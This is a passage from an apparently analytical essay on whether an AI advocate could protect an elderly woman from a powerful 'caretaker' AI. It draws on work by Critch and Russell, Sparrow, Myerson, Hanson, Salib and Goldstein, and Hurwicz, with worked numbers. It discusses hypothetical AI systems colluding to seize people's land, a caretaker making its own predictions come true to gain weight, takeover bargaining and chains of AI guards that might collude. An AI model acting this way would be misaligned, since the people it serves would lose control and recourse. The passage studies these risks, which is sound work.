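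In their example, Alice and Bob ask a robot to divide a cake that neither has seen. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second plan, although neither cares what colour the cake is.

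A plan is *Pareto-optimal* if no other plan is better for one principal without being worse for another, with each principal judging by their own beliefs. Critch and Russell proved that an agent following such a plan has to keep adjusting how much each principal's interests count. It multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal gave to everything the agent has since observed.

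Suppose the caretaker gave each of ten unrelated events a probability of 0.9, the woman gave each 0.6, and all ten happened. The ratio of the caretaker's weight to hers is then

(0.9 / 0.6)¹⁰ ≈ 57.7,

which gives the caretaker 57.7 / 58.7, or about 98 per cent of the total. It would already have had 88 per cent after five events. The rule punishes overconfidence, so if only six of the ten events had happened, the caretaker would have been left with about 4 per cent. But a caretaker with far more data than any human will usually be the better forecaster.

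This rule makes the woman's wishes count for less when she is wrong about the rainfall or the bus timetable. That goes much further than trusting the better forecaster's predictions, which would be sensible. The caretaker also runs the buses, so it can make some of its own predictions come true and gain weight each time.

She doesn't have to accept such a plan. The theorem assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs, still disagree, and settle the plan before the agent starts work. If she had adopted all of the caretaker's beliefs beforehand, the weights would have stayed equal, as in an older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. She could also keep her own beliefs and insist on fixed weights. In the cake example, at least one principal would then expect less than the bet offered, but she wouldn't risk losing almost all of her representation over a few bad forecasts.

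Critch and Russell hope that research like this will make it easier for rival countries to share a powerful AI instead of racing to build their own. Two countries that forecast about equally well might reasonably accept a bet on whose forecasts will be more accurate. An eighty-year-old woman who makes that bet with a caretaker will almost certainly lose, so she needs an advocate that doesn't treat the caretaker as a principal, even if the caretaker pays for the advocate's computers.

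## What could make a caretaker heed an advocate when humans can enforce nothing

An advocate that answers only to the woman still can't make the caretaker do anything. This leads to the central objection to the proposal, which is that the advocate seems to make no difference. If the caretaker cares about her, it will treat her well without an advocate, and if it doesn't care, it will ignore whatever the advocate says.

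Neither half necessarily holds, because a caretaker with good intentions can still make bad decisions, and one that cares nothing for the woman may have other reasons to listen to her advocate.

### Caretakers that mean well

A caretaker that wants the best for the woman may not know about the grave she visits. This kind of caretaker is the easiest to persuade, because it would want to know that it was making a mistake.

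The caretaker also has to weigh her interests against everyone else's. Suppose clearing her plot would benefit other residents by 300 units, while clearing a car park would benefit them by 280 and harm its users by 20, for a net gain of 260. If the caretaker thinks losing the house would harm her by 10, it will prefer her plot, with a net gain of 290. If the harm is really 100, clearing her plot gains only 200, and the car park is better. An advocate could correct the caretaker's estimate. But if no other plot is suitable, moving her still produces a net gain of 200, and the caretaker has made no mistake by its own standard. The advocate could then only dispute the standard or ask for better terms.

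A caretaker's aims can also drift. It might at first ask residents whether they want to move but, after dozens of small updates, consider only whether they will be content. An advocate with its own record of past decisions could point out the change, and a caretaker that still respected its earlier aims might reconsider.

Finally, a caretaker may be several systems that disagree or don't share information. The housing system might plan to move her nearer the clinic while the transport system plans to restore her bus route. An advocate that deals with both could tell one about the other's plans. In all these cases, the advocate is useful even though the caretaker is benevolent.

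### The pets of kind owners

Good treatment might not be enough even if the caretaker never made a mistake. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Sparrow (2023) recalls the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's remark that, if people were lucky, machines might keep them as pets. Sparrow answers that people would still be pets even if their owners were kind.

Sparrow relies on Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning that nothing forces it to take account of the other's interests and opinions. This is domination even if it never interferes. If the caretaker could have moved the woman out of her house whenever it liked, she was never free, even if it let her stay until she died. Sparrow suspects that writers on friendly AI have paid so little attention to this problem partly because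 many people think they are free as long as nobody stops them.

Governments interfere in people's lives too, but Pettit doesn't count this as domination if people can effectively contest the decisions. Sparrow says power must be "hostage to reason". A government has to justify what it does in terms that citizens accept, and it has to stop if they aren't convinced. As a last resort, they can overthrow it.

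An advocate provides only part of this. It can make sure the caretaker hears the woman's reasons, and press the caretaker to give its own. But the caretaker can still listen carefully, disagree and clear the house. By Pettit's test, an advocate without power leaves her as dominated as before.

Sparrow also considers an AI that will certainly never want to harm people. He thinks people would still be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. Only an AI that *could not* act against their interests would leave them free, and he doubts anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. Making its motives permanent would also preserve any mistake in its idea of people's interests.

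Pettit's "eyeball test" is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Someone who depends on a caretaker has good reason to flatter it. An advocate might reduce the need for flattery by making the person's complaints for them, but the caretaker would still know who they came from.

Sparrow concludes that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously should think again about AI research. That advice comes too late for someone who already lives under a caretaker. An advocate could improve how the caretaker treats her, but it can't make her free. If other AI systems stopped the caretaker from overriding a sound objection, they would check its power, but she would depend on them.

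### A caretaker's own promises

A caretaker indifferent to the woman might have promised not to move anyone without good reason, and it might want others to believe its promises. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) examines when a ruler with no judge above him keeps his word. The ruler needs captains to defeat rivals, and promises them a share of his island's income. Once he has won, he is tempted not to pay. Myerson shows that the ruler gains by gathering his captains in a court, where each hears how he treats the others. If he cheats one, they can all desert him, so they have reason to trust his promises.

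Suppose a rival appears once every five years on average, and the ruler discounts the future at 5 per cent a year. With his captains he has an even chance of winning each battle, and without them he always loses. If he cheats, he keeps the whole yearly income R until the next rival arrives, which is worth

R / (0.05 + 0.2) = 4R.

If he pays his captains a share w of the income, his position is worth

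(1 − w)R / (0.05 + 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 6.67 × (1 − w)R.

He does better by paying as long as w is below 40 per cent. But without rivals, cheating is worth R / 0.05 = 20R and paying is worth 20 × (1 − w)R, so he loses by paying anything.

A caretaker that nobody can challenge is in that last position. Even a caretaker with rivals has reason to keep its promises only to those whose support it needs, and the woman can't help it against them. Her advocate could remind the caretaker of its promise to her, but this would work only if training had left the caretaker disposed to keep promises for their own sake, or if someone whose support it needed also cared about the promise.

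### Rules that AI systems keep among themselves

Other AI systems are the most likely to make a caretaker heed an advocate, because they may have their own disputes to settle. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Prefer Law to Values* that people should worry less about whether future robots share their values and more about whether they obey the law. He compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retired person has few skills to sell and mainly needs neighbours who respect her property. If robots apply the same law to people as to each other, he thinks, people's "retirement income" should buy them a comfortable place in a very rich world. In a companion post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he points out that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace between people who are very different.

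*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* argues in reply that an AI that wanted people to be happy would in principle be far better for them than one that only traded with them. This is surely true, but law matters most if nobody has managed to build such an AI.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains why such law might hold without any kindness. Members of a large group commit themselves to side with whoever is under attack, so anyone strong enough to rob a neighbour would face a stronger group. A majority could agree to rob a minority, but the plotters would have to recruit that majority without anyone reporting them, and the robbery would set a precedent that could later be used against its own participants. Suppose an AI system would gain 2 units from joining a seizure of people's land. If the precedent gave it a 5 per cent chance of being the next victim and losing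 100, its expected loss of 5 would exceed its gain, and it should refuse to join.

The same post identifies a weak point: people and AI systems are easy to tell apart. If every system regards the line between the two as a natural place to stop, the chance of being next might fall to 1 per cent. The expected loss is then 1, less than the gain of 2, so a system does better by joining. The post therefore recommends blurring the line, with many kinds of AI and mixtures of humans and machines, and warns against ever giving the two groups separate laws.

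Equal laws might still not protect the woman. Suppose the AI systems agree that anyone may take over a site if they move its occupant to one with equal facilities. An AI that can run in any data centre would lose nothing under this rule, but a woman who has lived in one house for forty years could lose her home. Hanson's argument works only if the rules protect what people value as well as apply to them. An advocate could argue for that protection while the AI systems were still settling the rules.

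A commenter on Hanson's post adds that the law would have to prevent any one system from gaining central power. A caretaker stronger than everyone else combined could break the law without being punished.

### Trade as a reason for peace

People and AI systems might also obey the law because both benefit from it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. In their model, people and an AI with different goals can each attack or ignore the other. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side therefore does better by attacking, regardless of what the other does. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because the winner could destroy or capture the court meant to enforce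 it.

Courts can, however, enforce small bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a vaccine. In the model each bargain is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 of them peace has been worth more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein say that if the parties discount the future, they will generally just need more bargains. This is too optimistic, because at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, endless weekly bargains are worth only about 3,000, so attacking remains better. Daily bargains are worth about 21,000. The argument therefore holds only if trade is frequent or valuable enough.

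Salib and Goldstein's scheme also needs people to have something to trade. They argue that people could still have something to trade even if AI were better at every job. An AI short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its machines so that it could use its chips for more valuable work. But if it were short of energy, which people also need, it would do better to take the energy. They accept that their scheme fails against an AI that can win a conflict with almost no losses or has no use for human work.

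Trade might keep the peace with people in general and still give the caretaker no reason to leave the woman in her house. At eighty she isn't going to maintain servers, and once she has sold her land she has nothing else to offer.

### How an advocate could help others act together

Other AI systems may have reasons to restrain the caretaker but fail to do so because none will act alone. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) analyses citizens' defence of their rights as a coordination problem of this kind. Limits on a ruler last only if the ruler does better by respecting them, which requires enough citizens to agree on what counts as a breach and respond together.

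Hadfield and Weingast's *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) shows how buyers could deter a seller from cheating without police. In its model, a seller deals with two buyers who have different private views of what counts as breaking a contract. Cheating is unprofitable only if both buyers respond by refusing to deal for a period. Neither refuses unless it expects the other to, so they need a public body whose rulings both follow, and each must know that the other follows them.

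Now suppose the seller is the caretaker, and the buyers are two AI systems that supply its electricity and maintain its computers. The caretaker gains 3 by breaking a rule. A month's refusal by one supplier costs it 2, and by both costs it 4, so only joint action deters it. Refusing also costs each supplier 1 in lost business. Suppose the caretaker's breaches would otherwise cost a supplier 0.3 a month, and each month counts 90 per cent as much as the one before. Ending all these breaches from next month is worth

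0.3 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 0.3 × 9 = 2.7.

If the shared rules prevent a fraction f of the supplier's losses, it gains 2.7 × f. It joins only if this exceeds 1, so the rules must prevent at least 37 per cent of those losses.

An advocate can help by making a breach public. If it wrote privately to each supplier that the caretaker had moved the woman before answering her appeal, both would know about the breach, but neither could count on the other to act. If it published the appeal and the date of the move, each could tell that the other had seen them too. This works only if someone who learns of the breach can act on it.

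The rule must also be clear enough that everyone can tell whether the caretaker followed it. "Answer an appeal in writing before moving anyone" meets that test, but two honest systems could disagree about "treat residents with dignity". Hadfield and Weingast also say that the body that decides what counts as a breach must be neutral. The advocate can't be that body because it is on the woman's side, and an ombudsman would suit the role much better. But no set of rules can foresee every case, so their model also needs a process in which those affected can present evidence and argue about how the rules apply, and an advocate can properly do this for them.

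None of this gives the suppliers a reason to act for *her*. Hadfield and Weingast say that the rules must serve everyone whose help is essential to enforcing them, and a footnote adds that the rules need not protect anyone else. The woman's help isn't essential, because the caretaker would hardly notice if she refused to deal with it. Hadfield and Weingast's model also compares order only with disorder. It leaves out a third possibility, in which the AI systems keep rules that protect one another but let the caretaker take her house.

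To get the suppliers to act, her advocate has to show them why her case matters to them. One reason is the fear of becoming the next victim, though a clear line between people and AI weakens it. A better reason may be that a caretaker that counts dead residents as contented might also misreport how much electricity it has used. The suppliers would want to know this even if they didn't care about the woman. But if the caretaker breaks only a rule that protects people, and is completely honest with other AI systems, her advocate can give the suppliers little reason to act.

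### What people could fix in place beforehand

People could also make some commitments while they still have power. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand", a system that would automatically destroy resources an AI wants if it tried to seize control. In their example, war destroys 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each expects 40 per cent from fighting. That leaves 20 per cent to bargain over.

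People's bargaining position looks much worse against a caretaker. If the caretaker would win 99 per cent of the time and the fight would destroy only 1 per cent of resources, its expected share from fighting is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 per cent. It therefore has no reason to leave people more than about 2 per cent. A device that raised the destruction to 30 per cent would cut the caretaker's expected share to about 69 per cent, so people could bargain for up to about 31 per cent.

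However, this threat is far too large to carry out over a dispute about one house, such as the caretaker moving a resident. Salib and Goldstein suggest aiming it at the production of advanced chips, which they think people could do without more easily than AI could. But once housing and medicine run on those chips, destroying them might kill the people the threat was meant to protect. The caretaker would also have years to find the device and disable it.

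A smaller measure would fit her case better. People could set up a land register that transfers a house only when its owner signs with a secret digital key. The caretaker couldn't forge her signature, but it could still demolish the house. The register would stop it only if other systems refused to build on or trade land without a valid title. A prepaid fund and separate computers could keep her advocate running, but they wouldn't make the caretaker heed it. As with appointing an advocate early, people would have to guess which protections they would need.

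### Who guards the other AI systems

Most of these protections ultimately depend on other AI systems, which would also have to stay loyal. More AI systems could watch them, but something would have to watch those too. The economist Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, thinks an endless series of guards is logically possible but not inevitable, and describes several ways it can stop.

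A physical device may need no guard. For example, spikes in a car park slash the tyres of anyone leaving by the wrong exit, and drivers can't easily remove them, but a caretaker probably could. Voters can also act as the final guard by throwing corrupt officials out of office. People have lost this power in the woman's situation, and it was the only way of ending the chain of guards that kept people in charge.

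Three guards can also form a circle, in which the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first watches the third. Hurwicz says this works if being watched keeps each guard honest. But the three could also agree to share the treasure they guard, and for AI systems that can make binding deals, collusion might be just as stable as honesty. Self-interest sometimes favours honesty. Hurwicz describes officials who exposed bribe-taking in an agency partly because it helped their careers. But those officials had someone else who could promote them, and the example doesn't show who would reward an honest AI.

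The remaining possibility is what Hurwicz calls "intervenors", guardians whose ethical standards rule out corruption and who have enough power or respect to keep others honest. He says well-functioning societies try to choose such people as judges. For this to work with AI systems, training must have given at least some of them a lasting commitment to the rules.

The regress of guards guarding guards can end, but only in dispositions or incentives that people no longer control. The chance that the guards work depends on how they are arranged. If each of five systems guards the next, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being loyal, the chance that the whole chain holds is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. If instead any two of the five can stop the caretaker together, the chance that at least two are loyal is above 99.9 per cent. Both figures assume that the systems fail independently, but five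 systems with the same training lineage might all turn out disloyal for the same reason.

### What an advocate is worth

The woman can put a rough value on having an advocate with a simple expression:

value = e × n × h × D − F

Here e is the chance that the caretaker makes a mistake it could still correct, n is the chance that the advocate notices the mistake, and h is the chance that the caretaker heeds the advocate. D is the harm that a correction would avert, and F is the expected cost of false alarms. The dilemma covers two cases, a perfect caretaker, for which e is zero, and one that never listens, for which h is zero. In both, the advocate is worth −F, a small loss. It can be worth having only if the caretaker is fallible and also willing to listen, for whatever reason.

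Suppose 10 per cent of planned removals are wrong and the caretaker could still reverse eight in ten of those, so e is 0.08. If the advocate misses 61 per cent of the caretaker's mistakes, as in the earlier example of shared errors, n is 0.39. Let h be 0.5 and let losing her home wrongly cost her 100 units. The advocate also objects to one in ten of the sound removals, and each such false alarm costs her 5 in delay and worry, so F is 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.45. Then

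value = 0.08 × 0.39 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.45 = 1.56 − 0.45 = 1.11.

These numbers are invented, but they help to show what matters. If the advocate noticed 90 per cent of the caretaker's mistakes, and its own mistakes were unrelated to them, its value would rise to 3.15. If the caretaker heeded the advocate less than about 14 per cent of the time, the person in care would be better off without it.

An advocate can be more useful if it raises only objections the caretaker can check. Suppose it now catches 35 per cent of the mistakes and its false alarms reduce its value by 0.15, but the caretaker heeds it 70 per cent of the time. Its value then rises to 1.81. A single correction can also help other people. If the same flaw in the records would have made nineteen neighbours lose their homes, fixing it averts 2,000 units of harm instead of 100, and the 1.56 becomes 31.2.

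So far, the calculation has used the caretaker's standard, by which a removal is wrong only if she won't be content in the apartment. By her own standard, moving her against her will is certainly wrong, and the advocate can notice this without searching any records, so n is 1. If the caretaker could still reverse the decision eight times in ten, e is 0.8. The caretaker is much less likely to give up its standard than to correct a record, so h might be only 0.05. Even so, arguing from her standard is worth 0.8 × 1 × 0.05 × 100 = 4 units to her before costs, more than twice the 1.56 from checking the records. Her advocate should check the records and also tell the caretaker, every time, that she doesn't want to go.
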